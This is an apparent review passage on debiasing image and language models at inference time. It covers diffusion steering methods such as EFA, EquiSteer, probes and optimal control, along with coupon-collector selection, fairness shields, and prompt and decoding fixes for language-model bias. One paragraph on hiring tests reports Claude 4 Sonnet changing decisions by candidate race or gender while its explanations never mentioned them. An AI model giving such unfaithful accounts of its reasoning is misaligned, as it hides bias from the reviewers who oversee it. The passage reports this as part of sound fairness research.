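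In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) studied sampling settings more broadly, using small diffusion models trained on deliberately skewed data, as well as Stable Diffusion. Changing the settings could weaken or strengthen the skew, even though the trained model stayed fixed. They expected stronger guidance to increase the skew, because guidance tends to push pictures towards the average for their category. They expected extra randomness during denoising to reduce it by making rarer pictures more likely.

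The source rates p therefore depend on the model's settings. A developer who reports that a correction halved the skew has to state the guidance scale of the uncorrected model, since a lower scale might have achieved part of the reduction without the correction. Roos and colleagues also urge caution about the claim that models amplify the skew in their training data. They cite Seshadri and colleagues, who found that much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion disappears after accounting for the difference between detailed training captions and the short prompts used in tests.

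### Steering at the bottleneck

The main network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net, which passes the partly denoised picture through smaller and smaller layers to a bottleneck, then expands it again. The activations at the bottleneck coarsely describe the picture's content, and some directions among them correspond to attributes such as gender.

Parihar, Bhat and colleagues built on this in *Balancing Act* (2024) with a method called distribution guidance. They trained a predictor to estimate the distribution of an attribute from the bottleneck activations during denoising. The system uses these estimates to guide a whole batch of pictures towards the target rates, so nobody has to decide beforehand which pictures will show women. If the estimates for ten doctors add up to eight men and two women, guidance shifts the activations to bring the total closer to five and five.

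According to *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026), the method cannot correct a single picture and has difficulty with several attributes at once. It also seems to work better for some attributes than for others. In a comparison in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026), it reduced FD for gender from 0.56 to 0.22, but for race only from 0.56 to 0.54.

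Many newer image models, including FLUX and PixArt, have no U-Net and so no bottleneck of this kind. For these models, *Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion* learns vectors for each concept and adds them to the attention layers, while the model itself stays frozen. Most recent steering methods act on attention layers, which both kinds of network have.

### Steering where the picture reads the prompt

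At each place in the picture, a cross-attention layer gives every word in the prompt a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends the words' contributions using those weights. Steering at this layer can make the picture include a group not mentioned in the prompt.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, wanted to make generated images fairer without changing anything else in them. They noticed that earlier methods altered the surroundings along with the person. With the prompt "face of successful man with his house", methods that changed the man's race also changed the house, and gave some groups poorer or more dilapidated homes.

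Their method, Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA), adds the missing group to the competition between words. For "female", the layer's output becomes

softmax([QKᵀ/√d, A(z)]) × [V, V_female]

Here QKᵀ/√d contains the ordinary attention scores, and V contains the contributions of the prompt's words. V_female is the contribution of the added word, and A(z) is that word's score at each place in the picture. A small network computes A(z) from the current activations, z, so the added word can strongly affect a face and barely affect the wall behind it.

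Park and colleagues trained the small network on generated pictures of each group, and left the image model's own weights frozen. For "female", they used noisy pictures of women in two situations:

- When the prompt said "female", the added word had nothing to do, and they penalised any attention to it.
- When the prompt said "male", the added word had to counteract the prompt so that the model could still reconstruct the woman. They scored the reconstruction only inside the outline of the person and penalised attention to the word outside it.

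To generate a picture, EFA draws a group at random with equal probabilities and uses the matching scores. It no longer needs the outlines.

The tests of EFA used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 160 pictures for each of 36 occupations. They measured bias as the largest deviation from equal shares, divided by the largest possible deviation. For gender, EFA reduced this from 0.71, a split of about 85:15, to 0.06, or 53:47. Tossing a fair coin for each of the 160 pictures would also give about 0.06 on average, so the gender result is about as good as random drawing allows. For race, bias fell from 0.60 to 0.04. The tests used only random starts from which the original model drew a detectable face, which makes the task somewhat easier.

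EFA also changed the surroundings much less. Park and colleagues measured the pixel similarity of the areas outside the person before and after the correction. For prompts that described a background, EFA scored 29.7 dB, compared with 16.8 dB for Unified Concept Editing and 14.0 dB for a method that adds a fixed direction at the bottleneck. Preserving the background is useful if it was harmless, but EFA will also preserve stereotypes in the background if the model places CEOs in grand offices and cleaners in shabby ones.

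### EquiSteer and its gate

Gaintseva and colleagues also steer cross-attention, but they don't train a helper network. They run the model on contrasting prompts and use the differences in activations to compute a steering vector for each group, at every cross-attention layer and denoising step. The simplest way to use these vectors is to draw a group at random and add its vector throughout the denoising. This causes two problems. It may turn "a male nurse" into a woman, and it may mix the new group with signs of the old one. EquiSteer therefore works in three stages:

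1. A gate checks whether the prompt already names a group. At the first denoising step, it takes one layer and measures how closely the activations at each place in the picture align with each group's vector. It keeps the highest value. If this exceeds a threshold for any group, EquiSteer leaves the picture alone. The threshold lies halfway between the average for prompts that name the group and the average for neutral prompts.
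2. For neutral prompts, EquiSteer removes the part of the activations that lies along any of the group vectors.
3. It adds the vector of the randomly drawn group, at the average strength that appears when a prompt names that group.

The second and third stages repeat at every cross-attention layer and step, while the gate acts only once.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested eight occupations, with 1,000 pictures of each. They measured the parity gap, the difference between a group's share of the pictures and an equal share. For gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average gap fell from 0.403 to 0.051, or from a split of about 90:10 to 55:45. This is the reduction of "up to 87%" reported in their summary. The gap fell by about 80% in two newer models, SDXL and SANA. In Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures, the share of nurses shown as men rose from 0.7% to 43%, and the share of technicians shown as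 women rose from 0.7% to 37.5%.

Adding the parts one by one shows what each contributes:

| Version | Parity gap, neutral prompts | Women when the prompt says "female" | Men when the prompt says "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a group vector | 0.165 | 98% | 88% |
| Remove old signals, then add | 0.095 | 89% | 73% |
| With the gate as well | 0.051 | 99% | 99.5% |

More than a quarter of the requests for a man produced a woman without the gate, but almost every picture showed the gender in the prompt once it was added. The fall in the neutral gap from 0.095 to 0.051 is harder to explain, because for a neutral prompt the gate can only switch the correction off.

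These tests used prompts that state the gender, so they do not show how the gate would treat "the King of France", where the gender is known from history. Scenes with several people are also difficult because the gate makes one decision for the whole picture. With such prompts, the gap in SANA fell only from 0.295 to 0.155. Rewording single-person prompts made less difference, and Gaintseva and colleagues did not have to recalibrate for the new wordings.

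EquiSteer can also correct several attributes in one pass by running the full procedure for each in turn. When it corrected gender, race, age and body type together, the gaps in SDXL fell to 0.012, 0.047, 0.158 and 0.162 respectively. Each gap is measured separately, so most of the old people in the images could still be men.

Gaintseva and colleagues used CLIP to count these attributes, which is a concern given its mistakes on race. They therefore checked GPT-4o's labels against those of two people on 600 pictures, then repeated the measurement with GPT-4o and found reductions at least as large.

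### Finding where the model decides

If a prompt doesn't mention gender, the cross-attention layers receive no word that specifies it. Zaleska and colleagues asked which part of the network determines gender in that case, and suspected the self-attention layers, which pass information between parts of the image.

They generated pictures from neutral prompts such as "photo of a person" and recorded the activations at every layer and denoising step, averaged over the picture. A classifier then labeled each picture as a man or a woman. For each layer and step, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe predicts well, the activations at that layer and step contain the label information in a form that is easy to read.

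Probes on self-attention layers predicted gender much better than probes on cross-attention layers, and both did best near the middle of the network. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the random start contains scattered hints, perhaps of long hair in one place and lipstick in another, and that self-attention combines them into one consistent person.

The probe also supplies the steering vector. Its weights w point in the direction that best separates the two groups, and dividing them by their length gives a vector s of length 1. The update is

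H′ = H + αs

where H holds the layer's activations and α sets the direction and strength. With w = (3, 4), for example, s is (0.6, 0.8), and α = 10 adds (6, 8) to the activations. A negative α pushes towards the other group. Zaleska and colleagues apply this to between two and four self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, choosing those with the most accurate probes. They begin only after 15 denoising steps, because the probes are unreliable before that. Starting later also preserves more of the picture's layout.

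A probe shows only where information can be read, which may not be where the model makes the choice. The researchers therefore compared steering the same parts of the network after self-attention and after cross-attention. Steering after self-attention reduced FD for gender from 0.564 to 0.085, while steering after cross-attention reduced it to 0.365. Self-attention also worked better for age (0.273 against 0.612) and race (0.298 against 0.428).

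This result is compatible with EquiSteer, which nearly balances gender through cross-attention, because the two methods intervene differently. EquiSteer acts on every cross-attention layer from the first step and removes the existing signal before adding a new one. Zaleska and colleagues add a vector to a few layers once the picture has begun to take shape. Their result is good evidence that self-attention is the better place for a small, late intervention, but it doesn't rule out cross-attention for a larger one.

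Steering fewer layers causes less damage. Given "a photo of the USA president", SDXL usually draws Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Zaleska and colleagues steered 100 such pictures towards Obama:

| Layers steered | Pictures that showed Obama | Similarity to the original pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

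They also found that the model's activations differ depending on whether it draws a man or woman by default or because the prompt asks for one. A probe could tell the two apart in 62% of cases for men and 71% for women, where guessing would give 50%. The difference hardly mattered for balancing gender. Vectors from neutral prompts and from prompts that named the gender gave almost the same FD, 0.089 and 0.087, although the neutral ones changed the pictures slightly less.

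### Steering the whole process at once

Like TES, most methods that steer denoising towards a target rely on guesses about the finished picture. Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, instead run the process to the end, measure the result, and go back to correct every step. They worked with models that take no prompt, including two face generators.

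They treat denoising as motion. The picture x starts as noise at time 0 and moves to its finished form at time T, and the network determines its velocity f(x, t) along the way. They add a small push u at each moment:

dx/dt = f(x, t) + u

The problem is to find pushes for a batch of M pictures that bring the batch to the target rates without pushing harder than necessary. In control theory this is an optimal control problem, and the quantity to minimise is

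KL(p̂‖q) + (ρ/2) ∫ ‖U‖² dt

U contains the pushes for all M pictures. A classifier gives each finished picture a probability for every group, and averaging these probabilities over the batch gives the estimated rates p̂. The first term measures the distance between p̂ and the target q.

The second term is the effort penalty. The unmodified model already draws realistic faces, so a picture that stays close to its original path will probably remain realistic. Without the penalty, the pushes could produce the desired classifier output by distorting the faces. A larger ρ keeps the pictures closer to what the unmodified model would have drawn, but limits how far they move towards the target.

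The algorithm starts with no pushes and repeats three operations, usually about ten times:

1. It generates the whole batch with the current pushes.
2. It computes the mismatch with the target and works backwards through the denoising steps, finding how a small change at each step would have affected the mismatch.
3. It replaces each push u with ξu − ην, where ν is the effect found in the previous operation. The constant ξ is slightly below 1, and η = (1 − ξ)/ρ, so doubling ρ halves the correction.

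Luan and colleagues compared this with particle guidance, which pursues the same batch target but relies on guesses about the finished pictures. The table gives FD for one of the face generators:

| Target | Unmodified | Particle guidance | Optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of three age groups | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.028 |
| Equal shares of two genders | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.009 |
| Equal shares of four racial groups | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.038 |
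| 20% women, 80% men | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.017 |
| Equal shares of all 24 combinations | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.061 |

The last row is the hardest test, because it requires the right number of pictures for each combination of age, race and gender, such as young Asian women or old Black men. The correction reduced the share of pictures that would have to change group to match the target from about 57% to 11%.

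When the target was equal shares of age groups or races, particle guidance roughly doubled the generated faces' distance from real photographs on a standard measure of image quality. Optimal control slightly reduced that distance. Part of the reduction may come from balancing the groups, since the real photographs seem to have had the same mix as the target.

As in Tan and colleagues' work, the same classifier is used to guide the pushes and to measure the outcome. The objective also has a weakness: because p̂ averages probabilities, ten clear men and ten clear women give the same value as twenty androgynous faces that the classifier rates at 50% each. The image-quality scores are some evidence that the faces remained realistic, but they do not directly test for androgynous faces.

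The method also needs a batch large enough to estimate the shares. Luan and colleagues used 20 pictures for gender or race and 72 for the 24 combinations. Going backward through the network takes two to three times as much computation as going forward, so ten rounds take roughly thirty to forty times as much as ordinary generation.

### One picture or a whole batch

EFA and EquiSteer pick a group at random for each picture, while distribution guidance and optimal control steer a whole batch toward a target distribution. Separate random picks balance the groups only in the long run, as with random insertion into prompts. If a website shows four doctors per request and picks each gender by a fair coin flip, one request in eight will return four people of the same gender. A batch method would aim for two men and two women every time, as would per-picture steering if the software assigned the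 groups in advance.

Zaleska and colleagues draw one direction for the entire batch, so ten images of doctors requested together all shift towards the same gender. The average over many batches may be balanced even if few individual batches are.

An advantage of batch methods is that they estimate each group's share of the pictures, so they can keep steering toward women if too few appear. A method that draws a group for each picture normally doesn't check whether the picture shows that group. EquiSteer assigned "female" to about half of its technicians, but only 37.5% were women, so at least about a quarter of those attempts failed. In the same test, Fair Diffusion drew women and men equally, but 74% of its pilots were women and only 16% of its nurses were men.

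When someone requests a single picture, no method can make the result balanced, because one doctor has one perceived gender. A random draw can still give an equal chance of either gender, whatever other users have received. A batch objective makes no sense for a single picture, because with M = 1 and equal target rates, Luan and colleagues' first term is smallest when the classifier assigns equal probabilities to man and woman, so the algorithm would push towards an androgynous face. A service could avoid this by generating a balanced batch and showing the user one picture from it at random. The user would have the same chances as with a random draw, but the service would have to generate twenty pictures to deliver one.

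## Can a balanced set be guaranteed by selecting among outputs?

Generating extra pictures and returning only some of them requires only black-box access. Jiang and colleagues worked out how much this approach can guarantee. Their main method matches the target rates exactly, as measured by the attribute classifier, even though the user never learns the source rates. It needs extra queries because some of the pictures are discarded.

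Generating a fixed number of pictures and keeping a balanced subset fails whenever the batch contains too few members of a group. If a model draws women in 20% of its pictures of doctors, about 11% of batches of ten contain no women at all. Another option is to use a trial batch to estimate how often the model draws each group, then discard pictures of men at the rate that should even out the numbers, but any error in the estimate carries over into the result.

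### Choosing the groups before the pictures

Jiang and colleagues avoid both problems with the *random demand coupon collector*, named after a classic puzzle about how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of coupons. Suppose a user wants four doctors, each equally likely to be a man or a woman. The software takes three steps:

1. It draws a sequence of groups from the target distribution, such as woman, man, woman, woman.
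2. It queries the model and labels each picture until it has at least three women and one man.
3. For each place in the sequence, it picks at random among the unused pictures with that label. It discards the rest.

The result matches the target because the software chooses the sequence before it examines any pictures, and always returns that sequence. If the model rarely draws women, the second step takes longer, but the sequence stays the same. However, the software must not abandon slow requests and start again with a new sequence, because it would mostly abandon sequences with many women, and the results would include too many men.

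The pictures within each group also keep their original distribution, because the software uses only the labels to determine when to stop and picks at random among pictures with the same label. The pictures of women in the final set, for example, are a random sample of the model's pictures of women. This would not hold if the software chose the best-looking picture in each group.

The sequence in the example has three women and one man, which may not look balanced. When each picture has an independent 50% chance of showing a woman, only six of the sixteen possible sequences have exactly two women and two men. A user who wants that split can have the software draw only from those six. The guarantee holds for any rule for drawing the sequence, as long as the model can produce every group that could appear in it.

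### What an exact match costs

Suppose the source rates are 80% men and 20% women, and the target is equal shares. A single picture has a 50% chance of having to show a man, which takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 queries on average, and a 50% chance of having to show a woman, which takes 1/0.2 = 5. The expected number of queries is

0.5/0.8 + 0.5/0.2 = 0.625 + 2.5 = 3.125

Larger sets need fewer queries per picture, because the queries made to find women also produce men that the set can use. A set of two pictures takes an average of 2.5 queries for two men, 10 for two women and 5.25 for one of each. The average weighted by the probability of each combination is 5.75 queries, or 2.875 per picture. For four pictures, it is about 2.68 per picture. In a very large set, half the pictures must show women but only one query in five produces one, so the average approaches 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 queries per picture.

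Even a user who knew the source rates would need at least 2.5 queries per picture on average. That user could keep every picture of a woman and a random quarter of the pictures of men, which would be 40% of all outputs. Not knowing the source rates raises the average for a single picture from 2.5 queries to 3.125. Jiang and colleagues prove that no exact method without this knowledge can use fewer queries on average than the coupon collector for one picture. A better method may exist for larger sets, but the number of queries it could save grows no faster than the square root of the set's size. In the example, a hundred pictures require at least 250 queries on average, and the coupon collector uses at most 32 more than the best possible method.

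The coupon collector can be wasteful when the model is already balanced. If a model generates men and women equally often, its first picture has the right distribution. The coupon collector still needs two queries on average, because the first picture may not match the gender it is set to return. With sixteen equally common groups, it needs an average of sixteen queries for one picture.

Rare groups account for most of the queries needed to select a balanced set. If half of a large set must come from one group, selection takes 10 queries per picture selected when that group makes up 5% of the model's outputs, 50 when it makes up 1%, and 500 when it makes up 0.1%. In the tests of EquiSteer, only 0.7% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures of nurses showed men. Selecting equal numbers of men and women from that model would take about 71 queries per picture selected.

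If the model never draws a group that the target includes, no selection method can match the target exactly. The coupon collector would keep querying forever once its sequence called for that group. A user cannot easily tell whether the model never draws a group or only rarely does, because a group that is absent from 1,000 pictures could still have a source rate of about 0.3%.

### Accepting a small mismatch

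A user can generate fewer outputs by accepting a distribution somewhat different from the target. The table shows this trade-off for a large set, again assuming the model generates 80% men and 20% women.

| Accepted shares of men and women | KL divergence from equal shares, per picture | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 2.5 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.08 | 1.5 |
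| 80% and 20% | 0.19 | 1.0 |

Accepting 60% men instead of an even split reduces the number of queries by a fifth. An observer would need about 114 pictures, on average, to reach ten-to-one odds that the source was not balanced, compared with twelve for the unmodified model. The remaining imbalance favours men because the method saves queries by waiting for fewer women.

In the version with an error tolerance, the software stops when it has either filled its original sequence or collected enough pictures to certify that the error is small enough. Suppose it needs four doctors and has collected five men and two women. Of the sixteen equally likely sequences, these pictures can fill the eleven that contain no more than two women. The certified error is

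−ln(11/16) ≈ 0.37

for the whole set, or about 0.09 per picture. If the user's tolerance is at least that large, the software stops. When the original sequence requires more women than it has found, it draws a replacement from the eleven sequences it can fill.

The certificate depends on the pictures collected and the target, so the software still doesn't need to know the source rates. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for large sets, this version uses close to the fewest possible queries when error is measured by KL divergence. The tolerance applies to the whole set, so allowing 0.02 per picture means a total of 2 for a hundred pictures. If the total for all hundred were 0.02, the saving would almost disappear.

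The other version has a query cap, which suits a user with a fixed budget. If the software reaches the cap before it can fill its sequence, it draws a replacement in the same way. No method with a fixed cap can guarantee an exact match for every set of source rates, because all the pictures generated within the cap might show men, and then the software can return only men.

Jiang and colleagues simulated a model with eight unevenly represented groups to measure how many queries these versions save. The rarest group had a source rate of 3% and a target of 14%, so an exact match required at least 4.7 queries per output. Both approximate versions brought the KL divergence per output below 0.05 with about two queries per output. Estimating the source rates first did worse. For sets of 100, the setting with the fewest queries used 4.9 per output and left a divergence of 0.057. The most precise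 setting almost eliminated the error but used 242 queries per output, mainly because it discarded a large trial batch.

### Which prompts leave enough to select from

Selection works on whatever the prompt produces, so Jiang and colleagues tested it with several prompts. They generated 1,000 pictures for each prompt with each of three image models, HiDream-O1-Image, Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, labelled the pictures. The researchers then simulated requests for sets of 50 by drawing repeatedly from each pool of 1,000, treating the shares in the pool as the true source rates. The software used GPT-5.5's labels to select pictures, and the researchers used the same labels to score the results.

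The headshots showed people working in medicine, in 16 groups defined by two genders, two age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. The group photos showed three adults in one of eight permitted combinations of gender, age and race. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote fictional patient personas in four groups. The target was always an equal share for each group or combination. The picture results below are for HiDream. Its query counts are for nearly exact matches to the target, with caps of 500 queries per set of headshots and 1,000 per set of group photos. The persona counts are for exact matches.

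| Output and prompt | Outputs in a permitted group | Groups found | Outputs that matched the request | Queries per returned output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headshot, no group named | All | 3 of 16 | – | Match impossible |
| Headshot, told to choose a group at random | All | 5 of 16 | – | Match impossible |
| Headshot, group named | All | 16 of 16 | 97.4% | 3.1 |
| Group photo, told to choose at random | 2.8% | 6 of 8 | – | Match impossible |
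| Group photo, combination named | 62.4% | 8 of 8 | 21.9% | 11.9 |
| Persona, group described | All | 4 of 4 | 35.6% | 21.4 |
| Persona, county named | 98.2% | 4 of 4 | – | 1.7 |

With the neutral headshot prompt, HiDream generated 1,000 people, all of them young women, whom GPT-5.5 labelled as White, Black or Hispanic. When instructed to choose among the 16 groups with equal probability, HiDream produced some older women but no White women, and still no men. A likely reason is that the model handles each request separately and has no reliable way to follow an instruction to choose at random.

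Naming the group in the prompt worked so well for HiDream's headshots that selection had little left to correct. HiDream still needed 3.1 queries per picture, in large part because of chance. A set of 50 contains only about three people from each group, and the software often needs extra queries to find the last few. The other two models followed the prompts less reliably. GPT-5.5, the classifier, labelled 46.9% of FLUX's supposedly Hispanic people as Asian, and 22.4% of Qwen's. A nearly exact match took 5.1 queries per picture with FLUX and about 3.1 with Qwen. Some of the mismatches may be the classifier's mistakes rather than the image model's, since perceived ethnicity is ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues outline a correction for classifiers whose error rates are known.

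Selection was more useful for the group photos. HiDream produced the requested combination in only about a fifth of them, but another two fifths showed a different permitted combination, and the software could use those to fill other places in the set. Even so, it needed about twelve queries per returned photo. Qwen was far less suitable because one of the eight combinations appeared only once in 1,000 pictures. At that rate, an exact match would require at least 125 queries per photo.

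In the persona experiment, describing the desired group in the prompt made selection much less efficient. Each fictional patient had an American ZIP code, which placed them in one of four groups. These were the quarters of the Social Vulnerability Index, an official ranking of areas by factors such as poverty, housing and transport. Explicit prompts asked for a ZIP code in a particular quarter, while indirect prompts named a randomly chosen county and did not mention the index. The group labels came from the official data instead of a model.

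GPT-5.5 often chose the wrong quarter when the prompt specified one, and 99.5% of its errors were towards greater vulnerability. An exact match took 21.4 queries per persona with explicit prompts and 1.7 with indirect ones. After selection, the five most common cities accounted for 42% of an average set with explicit prompts, compared with 15% with indirect ones. The explicit prompts required the model to have learned how individual ZIP codes ranked, while the random counties in the indirect prompts supplied geographical variety. The indirect approach depends on finding something easy to randomise that is linked to the attribute, and counties work well for an index of places.

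Selection can also change characteristics it was not meant to balance. With explicit prompts, 60% of the unselected personas lived in areas with high housing costs relative to income. Selection reduced this share to between 35% and 41%, because housing costs are related to the index.

### Even numbers and random draws

The same headshots show why someone might prefer independent draws to a set with fixed numbers from each group. An auditor of face recognition software may want to know how often it mistakes two different people for the same person. Jiang and colleagues treated every generated face as a different person, so any match counted as an error. In HiDream's pictures, the software matched 94.7% of pairs from the same group but only 0.5% of pairs from different groups.

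The overall error rate therefore depends on how many pairs come from the same group. Fifty pictures form 1,225 pairs. If each picture is equally and independently likely to show any of the 16 groups, about 77 pairs will come from the same group on average, compared with 54 in a set that is as even as possible. The expected error rate was 6.4% for independent draws but 4.7% for the even sets, so an auditor who used even sets to estimate the error rate for independently chosen people would have underestimated it. The capped version of the coupon collector, with 200 queries per set, came much closer to the independent rate, at 6.1%.

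The 94.7% figure also shows how little variety there was within HiDream's groups, since the recognition software matched almost everyone in a group as the same person. The corresponding figure was 83.0% for Qwen and 3.7% for FLUX. Even if the coupon collector produced a perfectly balanced set, this lack of variety within groups would remain.

### Correcting a running sequence

The coupon collector assembles a set before returning anything. Other methods monitor an ongoing sequence and intervene when it becomes too uneven. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a classifier that accepts or rejects applicants one at a time. Software called a shield receives each applicant's group and the classifier's recommendation, and can override that recommendation.

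The shield decides when to override by planning backwards from the last applicant. It assigns an infinite penalty to every outcome in which the groups' acceptance rates differ by more than the permitted amount, and a fixed penalty to each override. The shield then makes the decision with the lowest expected total penalty, which rules out any path that could end in an unacceptable gap. It needs to track only the number of applicants and acceptances in each group, so planning for 100 applicants took about a second.

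The shield guarantees that the gap will be within the limit at the end of every possible run of a fixed length. Cano and colleagues tested this on standard data sets about income, credit, marketing and reoffending. The gap in acceptance rates exceeded the limit in 44% of runs without a shield and in none with one. At a limit of ten percentage points, the overrides usually reduced accuracy by less than four points. When the aim was equal acceptance rates among qualified applicants, the loss reached about 60 points in one data set.

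Fairness in each period doesn't guarantee fairness overall. Suppose one applicant from group A and nine from group B apply in the first month, and the system rejects them all. In the second month, nine from A and one from B apply, and it accepts them all. The gap in acceptance rates is zero each month, but over the two months the system accepts 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Cano and colleagues offer versions that certify the gap at the end of every period, but only if enough members of both groups apply.

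These shields may do nothing for a long time and then override several decisions in a row. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) make the interventions more gradual by overriding decisions at random, with a probability that rises with the imbalance. Suppose a website would show company A's advertisement 80% of the time and company B's the rest of the time, and the shield replaces A's advertisement with B's with probability 3(x − 0.5)², where x is A's share so far. A's share settles at about 70%, where the shield replaces about 12% of A's advertisements. Getting closer to 50% requires a probability that rises more steeply or starts rising at a lower share.

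An energy shield can guarantee with high probability that the share will stay within a tolerated range after an initial period and eventually settle within a narrower one. The earlier shields lack this long-run guarantee, but their guarantees hold in every run.

A shield can't turn a finished picture of a man into one of a woman the way it can turn a rejection into an acceptance, so *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess and colleagues, 2024) intervenes before the image generator draws the picture. It sets a deadline for each group to appear, such as at least once in every 50 pictures of business leaders. A counter tracks how many pictures remain before each deadline. When a deadline is close, the software adds an instruction to the next user's prompt, telling the model to show the missing group. It doesn't change prompts that already specify a group.

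This guarantees only a minimum frequency for each group, so the mix may still be very uneven. With four racial groups and a deadline of 50 pictures, the model could draw 47 Asian business leaders in a row before the software requested one person from each of the other groups. That sequence meets every deadline, although 94% of the people are from one group. Cheng and colleagues prove that two groups' long-run shares can differ by at most 1 − k/β, where k is the number of groups and β is the deadline. In this example, the limit is 1 − 4/50, or 92 percentage points. Shortening the deadline to four pictures would force equal shares, but the software would then have to control almost every prompt.

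The deadline method discards no pictures, so each returned picture needs only one query to the image model. But its guarantee assumes that the model always follows the added instruction and that the classifier labels the result correctly. If HiDream followed such instructions as rarely as it drew the requested combinations in the group photos, many deadlines would pass without the required picture. With the coupon-collector method, unsuitable pictures would be rejected and querying would continue.

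## How are language models debiased without retraining?

Groups are hard to count in text, so researchers usually test language models for stereotyped sentences, biased answers to ambiguous questions, and decisions that change when only a name changes.

CrowS-Pairs tests for stereotypes using 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. Testers compare the model's perplexity on the two sentences. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower perplexity means a more likely sentence. A model with no preference for stereotypes would favour the more stereotyped sentence in half the pairs. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measured rates of 68% to 71% for six open models. In other tests, the model continues a passage about a group, and a second model scores the continuation for stereotyping.

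BBQ is a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions, some of which describe ambiguous situations. In one question, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have a meeting the next morning, and the model must choose who forgot about it. The correct answer is "not enough information". Other versions of the questions include a fact that determines the answer, so a model cannot do well by always declining to answer. BBQ also has a bias score, which is positive when the model's answers lean towards stereotypes and close to zero when they lean neither way.

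Hiring tests swap the names on CVs, as Gao and colleagues did. These tests don't require target rates, because the aim is for a person's group not to affect the result.

Developers can reduce a language model's biases during training, for example by preference tuning or counterfactual data augmentation. They can also leave the weights fixed and change the prompt, the model's activations, or how it chooses each word.

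### Asking the model to be fair

The simplest approach is to tell the model to ignore the protected attribute. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this in hiring. They gave language models real CVs from the IT sector, varied the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four fairness instructions, which ranged from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed account of fair hiring.

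The instructions worked when the prompt contained little else. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was at most about two percentage points in four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added Meta's name, location and published culture description to the prompt. The gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

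Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, the same direction that Gao and colleagues found in most recent models. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps remained about as large when they removed it from the description.

Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before deciding eliminated the measurable racial gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gap back. Testing the reasoning prompt without that instruction would have missed this failure.

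The written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. A reviewer reading them one by one would have seen only ordinary reasons for accepting or rejecting someone, so detecting the bias required comparing decisions across names.

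More elaborate prompts can also have uneven effects. Li and colleagues tested a method called CAL, which has a model identify patterns in its own biased answers and then adds a warning about them to the prompt. CAL raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 21% to almost 100% on UNQOVER, a set of questions that can't be answered from the text provided, but lowered it from 71% to 56% on BBQ. The warning may have made the model choose "not enough information" too readily, which would help on UNQOVER but hurt on BBQ questions with a definite answer.

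A model can also check and revise its own words. Raheem (2026) tried this in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* with 100 English and 100 Urdu prompts designed to elicit stereotypes, such as a fill-in-the-blank sentence about what a member of some group is known for. The model proposed a word, checked it against eight written fairness principles, and revised it if it found a violation.

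GPT-4o-mini scored the words from 0 (biased) to 1 (fair). In English, its own average score rose from 0.52 to 0.76 with self-checking. The improvement was smaller for two small open models, Gemma 3 (from 0.53 to 0.68) and Qwen 2.5 (from 0.53 to 0.65), and almost absent for a third, Llama 3.2 (from 0.56 to 0.57). How well self-checking works seems to depend on how well a model recognises stereotypes and follows instructions about them.

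The procedure kept a revision only if GPT-4o-mini gave it a better combined score for fairness and fluency, although Raheem presents it as an alternative that needs no outside judge. Without GPT-4o-mini's filtering, some revisions could have made the text worse.

### Making biased words less likely

A model's knowledge of stereotypes can also be used to suppress them. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) introduced a method called Self-Debias, which computes the probabilities for the next word twice. The first time, the model receives the ordinary prompt. The second time, the prompt also includes a statement that the text is biased, for instance that it discriminates against people because of their gender. If the added statement makes a word more likely, Self-Debias reduces that word's ordinary probability:

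new weight = p(word) × exp(λδ), where δ = p(word) − p(word | bias-inducing prompt)

The rule applies only when δ is negative. Other words keep their probabilities, and λ sets the strength. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.10 with the ordinary prompt and 0.30 with the bias-inducing one. Then δ is −0.20, and with λ = 10 the new weight is

0.10 × exp(10 × −0.20) = 0.10 × 0.135 ≈ 0.0135

The weights no longer add up to one, so the system rescales them. If no other word's weight changed, the final probability would be 0.0135/0.9135, or about 0.015.

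The rule is not designed to balance probabilities between groups. In the earlier example, "The doctor picked up", "his" had a probability of 40% and "her" 10%. If the bias-inducing prompt raises "his" to 60% and does not raise "her", the weight of "his" falls to about 0.054 while "her" stays at 0.10. "Her" goes from a quarter as likely as "his" to nearly twice as likely. Setting λ to about 7 would have made the two weights equal, but a different sentence would need a different value.

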